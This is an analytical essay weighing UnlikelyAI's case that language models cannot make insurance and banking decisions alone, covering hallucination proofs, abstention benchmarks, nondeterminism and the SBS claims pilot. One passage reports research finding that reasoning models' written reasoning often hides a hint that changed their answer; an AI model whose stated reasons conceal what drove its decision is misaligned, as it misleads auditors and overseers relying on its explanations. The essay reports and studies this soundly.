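# UnlikelyAI's case against relying on large language models alone

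## The company and its argument

UnlikelyAI is a London company that makes software for decisions in banking, insurance and accounting, such as whether a policy covers a claim. Its founder and chief executive, William Tunstall-Pedoe, argues that the language models behind products like ChatGPT should not make such decisions on their own, because the models will always get some decisions wrong and nobody can easily tell which. The company sells an alternative that combines a language model with conventional, rule-following software.

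Tunstall-Pedoe had worked on an earlier generation of question-answering software. His first company, True Knowledge, later renamed Evi, built an "answer engine" in Cambridge that answered plain English questions from a database of separate facts. In 2012 it launched a voice assistant that people downloaded millions of times within months, according to Amadeus Capital Partners, which later invested in UnlikelyAI. Amazon bought the company that year and used much of its technology in Alexa, which came out two years later. Tunstall-Pedoe left Amazon in 2016. TechRound's *14. UnlikelyAI* dates UnlikelyAI's founding to 2018, while Butcher (2024), in *Alexa co-creator gives first glimpse of Unlikely AI's tech strategy*, dates it to 2019.

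Before it turned to insurance, the company was working on "safe, trustworthy and capable general AI", according to a profile at CSaP, Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy. When it raised $20 million in seed funding in September 2022, Tunstall-Pedoe told Fortune (2022) that it was "very unclear" whether big neural networks would lead to a generally intelligent machine, and promised a "contrarian fresh look". The company said little about what that meant until July 2024, when it told Butcher that its approach was "neuro-symbolic", a term explained below. By then it had about 60 staff.

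The first public deployment followed in June 2025, when Insurance Edge (2025) reported that SBS Insurance Services was using the system on claims. Lloyds Banking Group also ran a pilot. Around autumn 2025, the company opened a research lab in Holborn under Callum Hackett, a linguist and AI researcher from Oxford, who told TechRound that the lab would build public benchmarks and methods for verifying AI in regulated work. The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week* reported that the company had raised $25 million and was targeting banking, insurance and accounting. Tunstall-Pedoe still has a larger ambition. His 2026 essay *Breaking Through AI's Trust Ceiling* proposes a "Universal Language", a symbolic notation for anything people can express in words, and treats today's insurance and banking products as the first step towards it.

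### Spreadsheets and language models

A large language model (LLM) is a very large mathematical formula, called a neural network, whose numerical settings come from training on text. It produces its output one piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one. A symbolic system applies explicit rules to explicitly represented facts, and the company's favourite example is a spreadsheet. Tunstall-Pedoe told Smith (2024), a reporter for the technology site Sifted, that spreadsheets and databases give answers that are "always right", and that people would call it a serious bug if one ever miscalculated a cell. The publisher would fix the bug, and it would stay fixed, because such software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.

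The comparison is fair, but only in a narrow sense of "right". A spreadsheet adds up whatever figures someone types in, and if the formula leaves out a row, the total will be wrong every time even though the program has no bug. Symbolic software is right relative to a definition of what it should do, and somebody has to supply that definition. The definition is uncontroversial for adding two cells, but not for applying a policy that requires the customer to take "reasonable care".

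Symbolic software also cannot do much with a customer's letter, a photograph or a recorded phone call, so researchers combine it with neural networks, which can. They apply the term "neurosymbolic" to many such combinations, and Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the field a "broad church". In UnlikelyAI's version, the neural network turns language into structured facts and rules, and the symbolic part makes the decision.

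Suppose a phone policy covers accidental damage if the customer reports it within 14 days. An LLM-only system takes in the policy and the customer's email together, and the model itself produces the verdict, perhaps with a paragraph of reasons. In UnlikelyAI's design, software first converts the policy into a structure of linked conditions, which the company calls a Policy Tree and which people can check before anyone uses it. For each claim, the system then determines whether the damage was accidental, when it happened and when the customer reported it, sometimes with a language model's help. A deterministic program applies the conditions to those facts. If a fact is missing, the system can abstain by answering "don't know" or passing the case to a person. In either case, it leaves an audit trail of the facts and rules that led to the result.

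### The argument of "The Trust Ceiling"

Tunstall-Pedoe made the full case for this design in his 2026 essay *The Trust Ceiling*. The ceiling is a limit on how much work people will hand over to AI, and he thinks trillions of dollars of value lies beyond it. His standard is whether people have good reason to rely on a system, not whether they feel comfortable doing so, since people can come to rely on systems that they shouldn't. He says neural networks fail that standard in four ways: they make errors, present inventions as fact (hallucination), cannot properly explain their answers, and can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

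He doesn't number his steps, but the argument that some work will stay closed to these systems comes to roughly this:

1. A neural network is an approximation, so it always keeps an error rate above zero.
2. Its wrong answers are often as fluent and plausible as its right ones, and they turn up in places where a person would not think to look.
3. There is no bug to fix. In ordinary software an engineer can find the cause of an error and remove it for good, whereas errors in a neural network are a normal result of how it works.
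4. So anyone who uses the answers must either check all of them or let some errors through.
5. In some work, the errors that get through cost too much in money, reputation or legal trouble, and checking everything uses up the savings from automation.
6. Therefore neural networks cannot do that work alone, however good they become.

He adds that even a tiny error rate, over enough cases, becomes "a torrent of bad results". A system that is wrong 1% of the time makes 10,000 errors in a million decisions, and one that is wrong 0.01% of the time still makes 100.

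These totals prove less than they seem to. If claims handlers got 3% of a million claims wrong, they would make 30,000 errors, and nobody would conclude that people can't handle claims. Higher volume produces more good decisions as well as more errors. Volume matters more when the errors are all alike. A hundred handlers will misread an awkward clause in different ways, and someone may notice the discrepancy, while a single system may misread it the same way in every claim. A rule-based program with a wrongly entered rule also repeats its error, but it has the advantage that one correction, once somebody spots the mistake, fixes all later cases.

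### From "some errors remain" to "unusable"

Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on what an error costs, how likely someone is to catch it, and what checking costs. In a made-up example, a claims handler costs £10 a case and gets 3% of cases wrong, and each mistake costs the insurer £200. The full cost per case is £10 + 0.03 × £200 = £16. A model that costs next to nothing to run and gets 1% wrong is cheaper overall as long as its average mistake costs less than £1,600, eight times the cost of a human one. If the model's error rate falls to 0.1%, the break-even cost per mistake rises to £16,000.

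Suppose the model's mistakes are much worse, costing £5,000 each because they are so plausible that they go unnoticed for months. A 1% error rate would then cost an average of £50 a case, and the insurer should keep the handler. But a £4 check that catches nine errors in ten would reduce the cost to £4 + 0.1 × £50 = £9 a case, making the model cheaper than the handler again.

The fact that large language models still make some errors does not show that they are unusable for a particular job without figures for that job. The hardest conclusion to support this way is that they will remain unusable however much they improve, since each fall in the error rate makes them usable for more work. They would remain unsuitable for longer in work where a single error is ruinous, and in work where a firm owes someone a true account of why it made a decision. In the second case, the obstacle is the lack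 of an explanation, which a lower error rate would not provide.

When he talks to businesses, Tunstall-Pedoe argues from the cost of errors. In City AM's *Amazon Alexa inventor says most companies are getting AI wrong*, he said that many corporate AI projects fail because the machine learning "goes wrong every now and then" in ways that cost money, break regulatory requirements or damage the brand. Tom Mason, then the company's chief technology officer, gave the example of processing claims against a company's policies "in a way that's predictable". Mason went further with Smith and spoke of sectors with "zero [error] tolerance". No insurer or bank literally has zero tolerance, since all of them have procedures for correcting mistakes.

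UnlikelyAI has tried to quantify the cost of checking AI's output. According to an investor's summary of Tunstall-Pedoe's April 2026 interview on Tech Life, a BBC (2026) programme, only 41% of business leaders trust AI completely, only 22% get the return they were promised, and employees spend almost as much time checking AI's output as using it. These figures come from UnlikelyAI's own research, for which it commissioned the polling firm Censuswide to survey 1,000 business decision-makers. The press release, which appears as Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower, not faster*, reports that employees spend 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and 2 hours 30 minutes checking, verifying or redoing its output. From this the company estimates that checking costs large British businesses £29 billion a year in wages.

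I would not put much weight on the £29 billion figure.

The times are managers' estimates of what their employees do, and the survey gives no estimate of how long the same work would take without AI. If 2 hours 41 minutes of use and 2 hours 30 minutes of checking replace eight hours of work by hand, the checking is well worth the time. The respondents were also describing general use of tools like ChatGPT and Gemini, which is quite different from deciding claims. Although 41% of them said they trust AI's output "completely", 87% said they trust it at work. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) does report wider distrust, with more than half of some 48,000 people in 47 countries unwilling to trust AI. But Tunstall-Pedoe himself distinguishes between whether people trust a system and whether it deserves their trust, and these surveys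 measure only the first.

### People make mistakes too

The essay addresses the objection that people also make mistakes, and that firms manage this with reviews, audits and escalation. Tunstall-Pedoe replies that these safeguards depend on what human errors are like. We assume that an employee's mistakes are honest, and they cluster where the work is hard, so a supervisor knows where to look. People can also answer questions about their reasoning, often know when a task is beyond them, and learn from their mistakes. He says the opposite is true of neural networks, so their errors have "the wrong character" for the usual checks to work.

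This is a better argument than the one from scale. Applied to the example above, it means that a model's mistakes do more harm and that checks catch fewer of them, which could be true even if the model errs less often than a person. But both are matters of degree that firms can measure. Developers can also train a model to abstain when it is unsure. Tunstall-Pedoe grants that this is real progress but objects that it amounts to a statistical guess about whether the system is guessing. That is true, but a claims handler's sense of when a case is beyond them is fallible too, and an insurer only needs the signal to be good enough to send the right cases for review.

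He also overstates the contrast over explanation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that people don't report their neural activations when they explain themselves either; they explain in terms of content. This answers anyone who demands a complete trace of the mechanism, but a model's stated reasons may still have had no bearing on its decision.

The trade body techUK (2025) has a different view of what trust requires. It compares AI to a car. Nobody expects a car to handle every situation flawlessly, but a driver should understand its limits and warning signals. Tunstall-Pedoe could accept that standard, but he claims that neural networks don't meet it because nobody can predict where they will fail.

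He also responds to the expectation that better models will solve the problem. In the companion essay he notes that general-purpose models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in prose, which expert examiners then had to verify line by line. He contrasts this with AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system in which a neural network proposes constructions and a symbolic engine derives each step of the proof. AlphaGeometry may fail to find a proof, but it cannot produce an invalid one. The example shows the value of a mechanical check, but it is weaker support for keeping neural networks out of the reasoning, because a network could write the whole proof in a form that a program can check. Insurers face a harder problem, because no program can check whether a customer took reasonable care.

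### The language models inside the product

UnlikelyAI's product contains LLMs, and Tunstall-Pedoe calls neural networks indispensable for language, images and sound. But he objects to letting them make decisions that need guarantees.

But the first premise, that every neural network keeps some error rate, then also applies to Tunstall-Pedoe's own system. Suppose a claim depends on five facts, and a language model gets each of them right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them would change the verdict, the system reaches the right verdict for the right reasons in 0.99⁵, or about 95%, of cases, even though the symbolic part never makes a mistake. Tunstall-Pedoe himself argues that errors accumulate along a chain when he criticizes AI agents that use calculators and databases.

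The companion essay acknowledges "a residue of neural risk" and gives two main reasons for thinking it manageable. First, the system converts a policy once and may then apply it to tens of thousands of claims, so it is practical for the company to check the conversion far more carefully than anyone could check each answer. Second, the questions that remain in each case are narrow, the model can answer "don't know", and each answer appears in the audit trail, where someone can dispute it. This case for the design is reasonable, and more modest than the company's publicity. In the survey's press release, Tunstall-Pedoe calls the company's models "fully accurate", and he told Maddyness, a start-up news site, that they work "with no hallucinations".

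The audit trail accurately records the symbolic computation but does not show how the neural part arrived at its symbols, as *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) explains. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) therefore recommends that auditors examine both layers. If the language model misreads the date in a customer's email, the trail will correctly record that the program applied the 14-day rule to the wrong date. A handler still has to compare the entry with the email to catch the error, though this is quicker than judging the whole claim afresh.

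## Are these faults built into language models?

UnlikelyAI's own product uses a language model to read documents, so whether these models' faults are permanent matters even to the company. In two essays for TechRadar, its vice-president (VP) of engineering says they are. *I’m an AI engineer but I don’t trust artificial intelligence yet* appeared soon after OpenAI launched its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, and *AI conversations at Davos have sprinted ahead* (2026) followed the World Economic Forum. Between them, the essays claim that LLMs inevitably hallucinate, can't tell users when they don't know something, don't reliably give the same answer twice, can't show how they reached an answer, and have stopped improving. The evidence is fairly strong that LLMs can't show how they reached an answer, and very weak that they have stopped improving.

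### Hallucination

The VP writes that "one cannot have an LLM without" hallucinations, because LLMs work by statistics. Similarly, someone who bets on horses will sometimes lose, however much they know about them.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) seemed to prove that these faults are built into language models, using a method that goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. They list all the models in rows and all possible questions in columns. They then define a "truth" in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on down the diagonal. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. A second version of the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

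The proof is valid, but it shows less than its title suggests. The "truth" in it is constructed only to contradict the models, and nothing connects it to the facts an insurer needs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover errors on problems within a model's computing power, and whether a customer reported a broken phone within 14 days is surely such a problem. Failing on infinitely many questions also doesn't mean failing often. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many, but hardly anyone would notice. A 2025 reply makes this objection in its title, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

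The proof covers any program that learns only from examples of questions and answers, not just neural networks. It doesn't apply to a system if someone supplies information about the right answers in another way, such as a database or a set of logical rules. UnlikelyAI's Policy Tree would qualify, but Xu and colleagues also mention the search engines and calculators that ChatGPT already used.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more useful account, because it predicts which errors to expect. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They start with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, and a model that has never seen someone's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. To turn this into mathematics, they compare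 writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and show that roughly

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging.

The exact version subtracts two corrections. One is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities match how often things are true. The paper also estimates a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

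That holds for a "base model", which has only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable after pretraining. Their counterexample is a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is hardly a language model, and UnlikelyAI could fairly call it a symbolic system. So the example shows that hallucination is not logically necessary, but not that a model as broad as ChatGPT could eliminate it.

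Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive the later training that should remove them because developers try to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human feedback can also encourage guessing, since raters often prefer confident answers.

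"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence threshold *t*, then giving one point for each correct answer and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong one. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

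The VP is therefore right that a model that answers everything will sometimes be wrong. But developers can change how often a model answers without the necessary information.

### Saying "don't know"

In the earlier TechRadar essay, the VP says that LLMs are "unable to notify users" when they hallucinate, whereas a spreadsheet displays an error message. But LLMs differ noticeably in how well they abstain from answering, which suggests that this fault is not built into them.

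The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions from fields such as law, health and business. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Astra failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, which does not mean that most of its answers were wrong.

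A low rate does not show that a model knows much, either, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B.

The hallucination rate is more informative when combined with accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share on the page, and had a net score of 46. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies it got about 59% right and just under 5% wrong. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, as the table shows by scoring the same answers under different penalties.

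| Points lost per wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1, score per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon, score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 9 | −130 | 17 |

An insurer that can pass hard cases to a person should care most about the bottom row.

Models have also improved at this. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark was new, and the best scored 13. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the hallucination rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. The later 59% comes from a revised test that dropped questions most models had mastered, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse. The VP's remark that newer models "hallucinate even more" was a reasonable worry about o3 and o4-mini, but it does not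 describe the trend since then.

An insurer still shouldn't be too reassured by these figures, but it shouldn't be too alarmed either, because the benchmark tests a model's recall, while a claims system is given the policy and the customer's email.

UnlikelyAI's symbolic program can detect with certainty that a date is missing, but not that a date is wrong. To catch a wrong date, it needs the language model to flag uncertainty while reading the email. Tunstall-Pedoe cites the model's ability to answer "don't know" as one of his reasons for trusting the design. If LLMs couldn't do this, it would undermine UnlikelyAI's product too.

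### Different answers to the same question

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The VP writes that an LLM "could never guarantee" identical output for identical input.

Most of this variation is deliberate. The software picks each piece of text at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, which makes the writing less repetitive. Developers can turn off the random selection so that the software always takes the most probable piece. Even then, the output often varies, although in principle it shouldn't.

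The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch can depend on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the server adds numbers. When two candidate words are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the customer's answer may then differ as well.

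*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows how to remove this effect. They gave a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with random selection off, and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In one speed test, an improved version of the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

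So "never" is wrong, provided the firm keeps the same model, software and hardware. It is less clear how much the firm gains from repeatability. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials, though the right answer is one. Making the model repeatable would have produced the same wrong answer each time. Variation can even be useful. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person, the inconsistency shows that it is guessing, and researchers use such inconsistency to detect hallucinations.

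Repeatability also applies only to identical inputs, and two customers rarely describe the same accident in the same words. Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, points to evidence that changing only the names in a problem can greatly affect how well an LLM reasons. UnlikelyAI's rules will treat both customers alike once the facts are in the system, but a language model first has to turn each customer's description into those facts.

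### Explaining an answer

The VP calls LLMs "black boxes" and says that symbolic AI can show each step of a decision "without hallucinating the explanations". LLMs can also give reasons, and many now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but an auditor can't simply read that chain to learn how the model reached its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such reasoning reveals what influenced a model's answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint caused a model to switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. In the rest, a reader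 would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it.

These models are old now, and the hints were artificial. But the result is worrying for insurance, where a claims decision might depend on something the firm is not supposed to consider, while the written reasons look legitimate.

The alternative is to look inside the network. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was moving from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already used such tools in monitoring, but the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

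d’Avila Garcez is no more optimistic, and calls the extraction of knowledge from networks as large as LLMs "a daunting task, if not impossible". He recommends measuring the "fidelity" of any symbolic description, meaning how closely it matches what the network does. If a set of rules agrees with a network in 95% of cases, it gives the wrong account of one decision in twenty, and the auditor doesn't know which one.

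This is the VP's strongest criticism. A program that applies written rules needs no such reconstruction, because the auditor can read the rules that produced the result. But this advantage applies only to the symbolic step.

### The "insurmountable wall"

The earlier TechRadar essay ends with the claim that current models "have reached an insurmountable wall". In December 2025, d’Avila Garcez wrote that relying on ever larger models had failed, because it had not produced artificial general intelligence, a system able to adapt to almost any task.

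Language models' abilities kept improving in 2026, contrary to the claim that they had hit a wall. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and had already helped to solve long-open problems. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

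One can reject the idea of a wall without believing the opposite extreme. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", roughly the point at which AI's progress escapes human control or understanding. The experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed, saying that AI could not yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. A model can still get much better at tasks such as reading insurance claims without reaching the singularity.

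A narrower version of the charge is defensible. Better performance in mathematics does not guarantee that any single answer is correct, and on most of the factual questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, it still guessed wrongly instead of declining to answer. The VP comes closer to this narrower charge in the later TechRadar essay. He or she no longer mentions a wall, accepts that the question "isn't whether to abandon LLMs", and asks whether firms choose them too readily for work that needs high reliability.

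### What counts as an LLM-only system

The mathematical results also raise the question of whether these criticisms of language models alone apply to systems that combine them with symbolic software. OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version for Lean, a symbolic program that checks every logical step. A neural network produced the argument and Lean verified it. Ordinary products also combine the two. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the models for writing code and operating computers, and a model that runs its own code is using symbolic software.

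Some neurosymbolic researchers see this as a victory. d'Avila Garcez says that "agentic AI becomes neurosymbolic" once an LLM's code runs and manipulates symbols, though reading and writing symbols isn't enough to make an LLM neurosymbolic. Gary Marcus made a similar case in his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, crediting much of those models' success to the code they could run.

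If a chatbot with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic, the VP's contrast between unreliable LLMs and reliable neurosymbolic AI no longer describes the market, because many leading products would count as neurosymbolic and still hallucinate. The label would be too broad to help anyone choose between products. In a 2025 article, d'Avila Garcez says that neurosymbolic AI should "never hallucinate", and counts as an early example AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is mostly a neural network. Researchers at CodeX, a research centre at Stanford, treat the matter as unsettled. In Stanford Law School's *Overcoming the Reasoning and Reliability Limitations of LLMs*, they ask what a system gains and loses when it moves reasoning out of the network and into code.

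For an insurer, it is more useful to ask which part of the system makes the decision. Suppose a model reads a claim, uses a calculator to add up the repair bills, and then decides whether the policy covers the damage. The calculator guarantees only the total, so for deciding coverage this is still an LLM-only system. If the model instead writes a new program for each claim, each program will run reliably, but the next one may interpret the policy differently. UnlikelyAI avoids this by fixing the rules in advance.

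That is an advantage over both arrangements, but an insurer could get it without UnlikelyAI by having a general-purpose model draft the rules, getting its own staff to correct them, and running them as ordinary software. To justify its price, UnlikelyAI has to read policies and claims more accurately than this alternative does, or make the checking cheaper.

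## The insurance claims pilot at SBS

SBS Insurance Services, a firm in Cannock, handles claims for British household insurers in areas such as home, travel and electronics, according to Welcome to the Jungle's *SBS Insurance Services*. It had already tried language models, but the models' explanations weren't fit to show a regulator, according to an UnlikelyAI case study that The Innovator summarized. In the 2025 pilot, UnlikelyAI's system decided the claims it could and left the rest to SBS's staff.

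### How the system decides a claim

UnlikelyAI converts each policy into its Policy Tree before any claim comes in. Deirdre Meehan, an engineer at the company, said in a talk on neurosymbolic AI that the software works from the policy and some "training scenarios", which show what kinds of rules the system will need. The system then answers each claim with "yes", "no" or "don't know".

Here is an invented example. A home insurance policy covers the theft of a bicycle away from home if the customer had locked it to a fixed object and had not left it for more than 24 hours. A customer writes: "I locked my bike to the railings at the station on Friday evening. When I got back on Sunday morning it was gone." The audit trail might look like this:

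| Condition | What the customer wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole the bicycle | "it was gone" | yes |
| The customer locked it to a fixed object | "to the railings" | yes |
| The customer left it for no more than 24 hours | "Friday evening", "Sunday morning" | no |

The program requires all three conditions, so it returns "no". If the customer had written only that the bike was gone "when I got back", the program could not determine how long the bike had been there. It would return "don't know", and a claims handler would have to ask.

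### Where errors can still enter

The "no" in this example may be wrong. If a thief took the bicycle on Friday night, the customer had left it for only a few hours by then and could argue that the policy covers the theft. The person or system translating the policy has to choose between these two readings, perhaps without noticing that there are two, and the program will apply that choice to every similar claim. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes ambiguity as a central obstacle in this kind of translation and notes that researchers rarely scrutinize the translation step. It proposes producing several logical versions of the same sentence and having a program check whether they are equivalent. If they aren't, a person needs to look at the wording.

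The system can also misread the claim. Suppose the customer had written "I left it by the railings with the lock on". The bicycle was locked, but probably not to anything. If the language model records that it was locked to a fixed object, the insurer may pay a claim that it shouldn't.

Finally, the rules themselves can be wrong. The insurer may have raised the limit to 48 hours in an amendment that nobody gave to the system. Comparing the tree with the original policy would not reveal this, because the two match.

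### "At least 99% certain"

Tom Fairey, UnlikelyAI's chief growth officer, told Insurance Times that the system answers only when it is "at least 99% certain". A program that applies rules does not produce such a percentage, because each fact is either available to it or not. Something else must estimate the probability that the system has interpreted the claim and the policy correctly.

The simplest way to do that is to ask the language model how confident it is, but Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that models consistently overstated their confidence. Asking the same question 100 times worked better. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely the answer was to be right, and for OpenAI's o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. A company could also use past claims to find the confidence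 score above which 99% of answers were right, which works as long as new claims resemble the old ones. Fairey didn't say which method UnlikelyAI uses, and the company does not appear to have published it.

Amazon has published much more about a similar product, Automated Reasoning checks, which checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy, such as whether a customer qualifies for a refund. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. As at UnlikelyAI, software translates the policy into logic in advance, and experts can correct the translation. Three language models then separately translate each chatbot answer into logic, and a program called a solver compares the translations. By default, the system gives a verdict only if all three translations agree in meaning, and "certainty" here refers only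 to that agreement.

The solver can work through the rules better than a language model. In one example, a pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit a park, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough. The obvious price is $35.75. But the park also sells $15 of credit for $9, and using it lowers the total to about $35.34, even though it reduces the discount. Two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer, while the solver found the cheaper combination.

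An and colleagues tested the system on 563 answers, three times each, using policies that no person had corrected. Of these 1,689 decisions, 179 were approvals, and ten of the approvals were wrong. The same results give very different percentages, depending on what one counts:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Decisions that were not wrong approvals | 99.4% |
| Precision | Approvals that were right | 94.4% |
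| Accuracy | All decisions that were right, counting a failure to approve a valid answer as an error | 42.4% |
| Recall | Valid answers that the system approved | 14.9% |

A system that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, so An and colleagues also report recall. They argue that the low recall is acceptable because a wrong approval does real harm, whereas the chatbot can revise an answer that fails the check or pass the customer to a person. That is sensible for their purpose, but a "99%" in this field means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. AWS's announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertised "up to 99% accuracy".

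An and colleagues got better results when people corrected the automatic translation of Ryanair's refund rules by hand. The translation had missed exceptions in a different part of the document. It had also been unclear whether a passenger whose flight left five hours late could get a refund after taking the flight. Of 62 test cases, the uncorrected version approved 13, two of them wrongly. After several hours of human work, the system approved 20, all correctly. The test was small, and people had used some of its cases while making the corrections, but it supports Tunstall-Pedoe's argument that checking a policy carefully once is worth the effort.

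### The results

In June 2025, the two companies announced that the system had automated 40% of SBS's test claims with 99% accuracy, compared with about 52% for LLMs, as Insurance Edge reported. UnlikelyAI later told TechRound that the system was automating 50% of digital claims and that each handler was processing 1.7 times as many claims.

All these figures come from the companies. Recamara, in *SBS Insurance Services' pilot project with alternative AI system*, and TechInformed attributed the pilot's results to them and mentioned no independent check. The companies' announcement gave neither the number of test claims nor the method for deciding which answers were right. A small test can't establish a 99% rate very precisely. Even if the system decided 400 claims and got four wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 2.5%.

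The productivity figure is at least consistent with the rest. If the system takes half the claims and the other half need as much work as before, the total number of claims processed per handler can double. A rise to 1.7 times the old number implies that the remaining claims take about 18% longer than the old average, which makes sense if the system is taking the easy ones.

The 99% is harder to interpret, because the companies called it "accuracy" in June 2025 and UnlikelyAI called it "precision" in the later figures. Precision is the share of cases given a certain label, such as "covered", that deserve it. Suppose the system labels 300 claims "covered" and 100 "not covered", and is wrong about three of the 300 and 20 of the 100. Its precision for "covered" is 99%, but its accuracy on all 400 decisions is only about 94%, and 20 customers have been wrongly refused payment. The case study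 refers to "99%+ accuracy on definitive answers", which suggests that UnlikelyAI is wrongly using "precision" to mean accuracy across all the yes and no answers.

### A fair comparison with language models

At the rates in the June figures, UnlikelyAI's system would decide 400 of 1,000 claims, get about four of them wrong, and send the other 600 to people. A language model that answered all 1,000 with 52% accuracy would get 520 right and 480 wrong. An insurer would prefer the first system, but the comparison doesn't show which is better at deciding claims, because UnlikelyAI's could leave out the hard ones. If its abstentions counted as failures, its accuracy would be about 396 out of 1,000, or 39.6%, lower than the language model's.

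The companies also said the system reduced "miscategorisation by 99%". They didn't explain the calculation, but cutting the error rate from 48% to 1% is a 98% reduction, while cutting the number of errors from 480 to four is a 99% reduction. If they used the number of errors, they counted the system as avoiding mistakes on 600 claims that it never decided.

A fair test would compare the systems at equal coverage, the share of claims a system decides itself. Both would receive the same claims, policy and training scenarios, and each would decide the 400 claims on which it was most confident. Testers could estimate the language model's confidence by having it answer each claim several times. They should repeat the comparison at other levels of coverage, since one system might be better on the easiest fifth of claims and worse beyond that.

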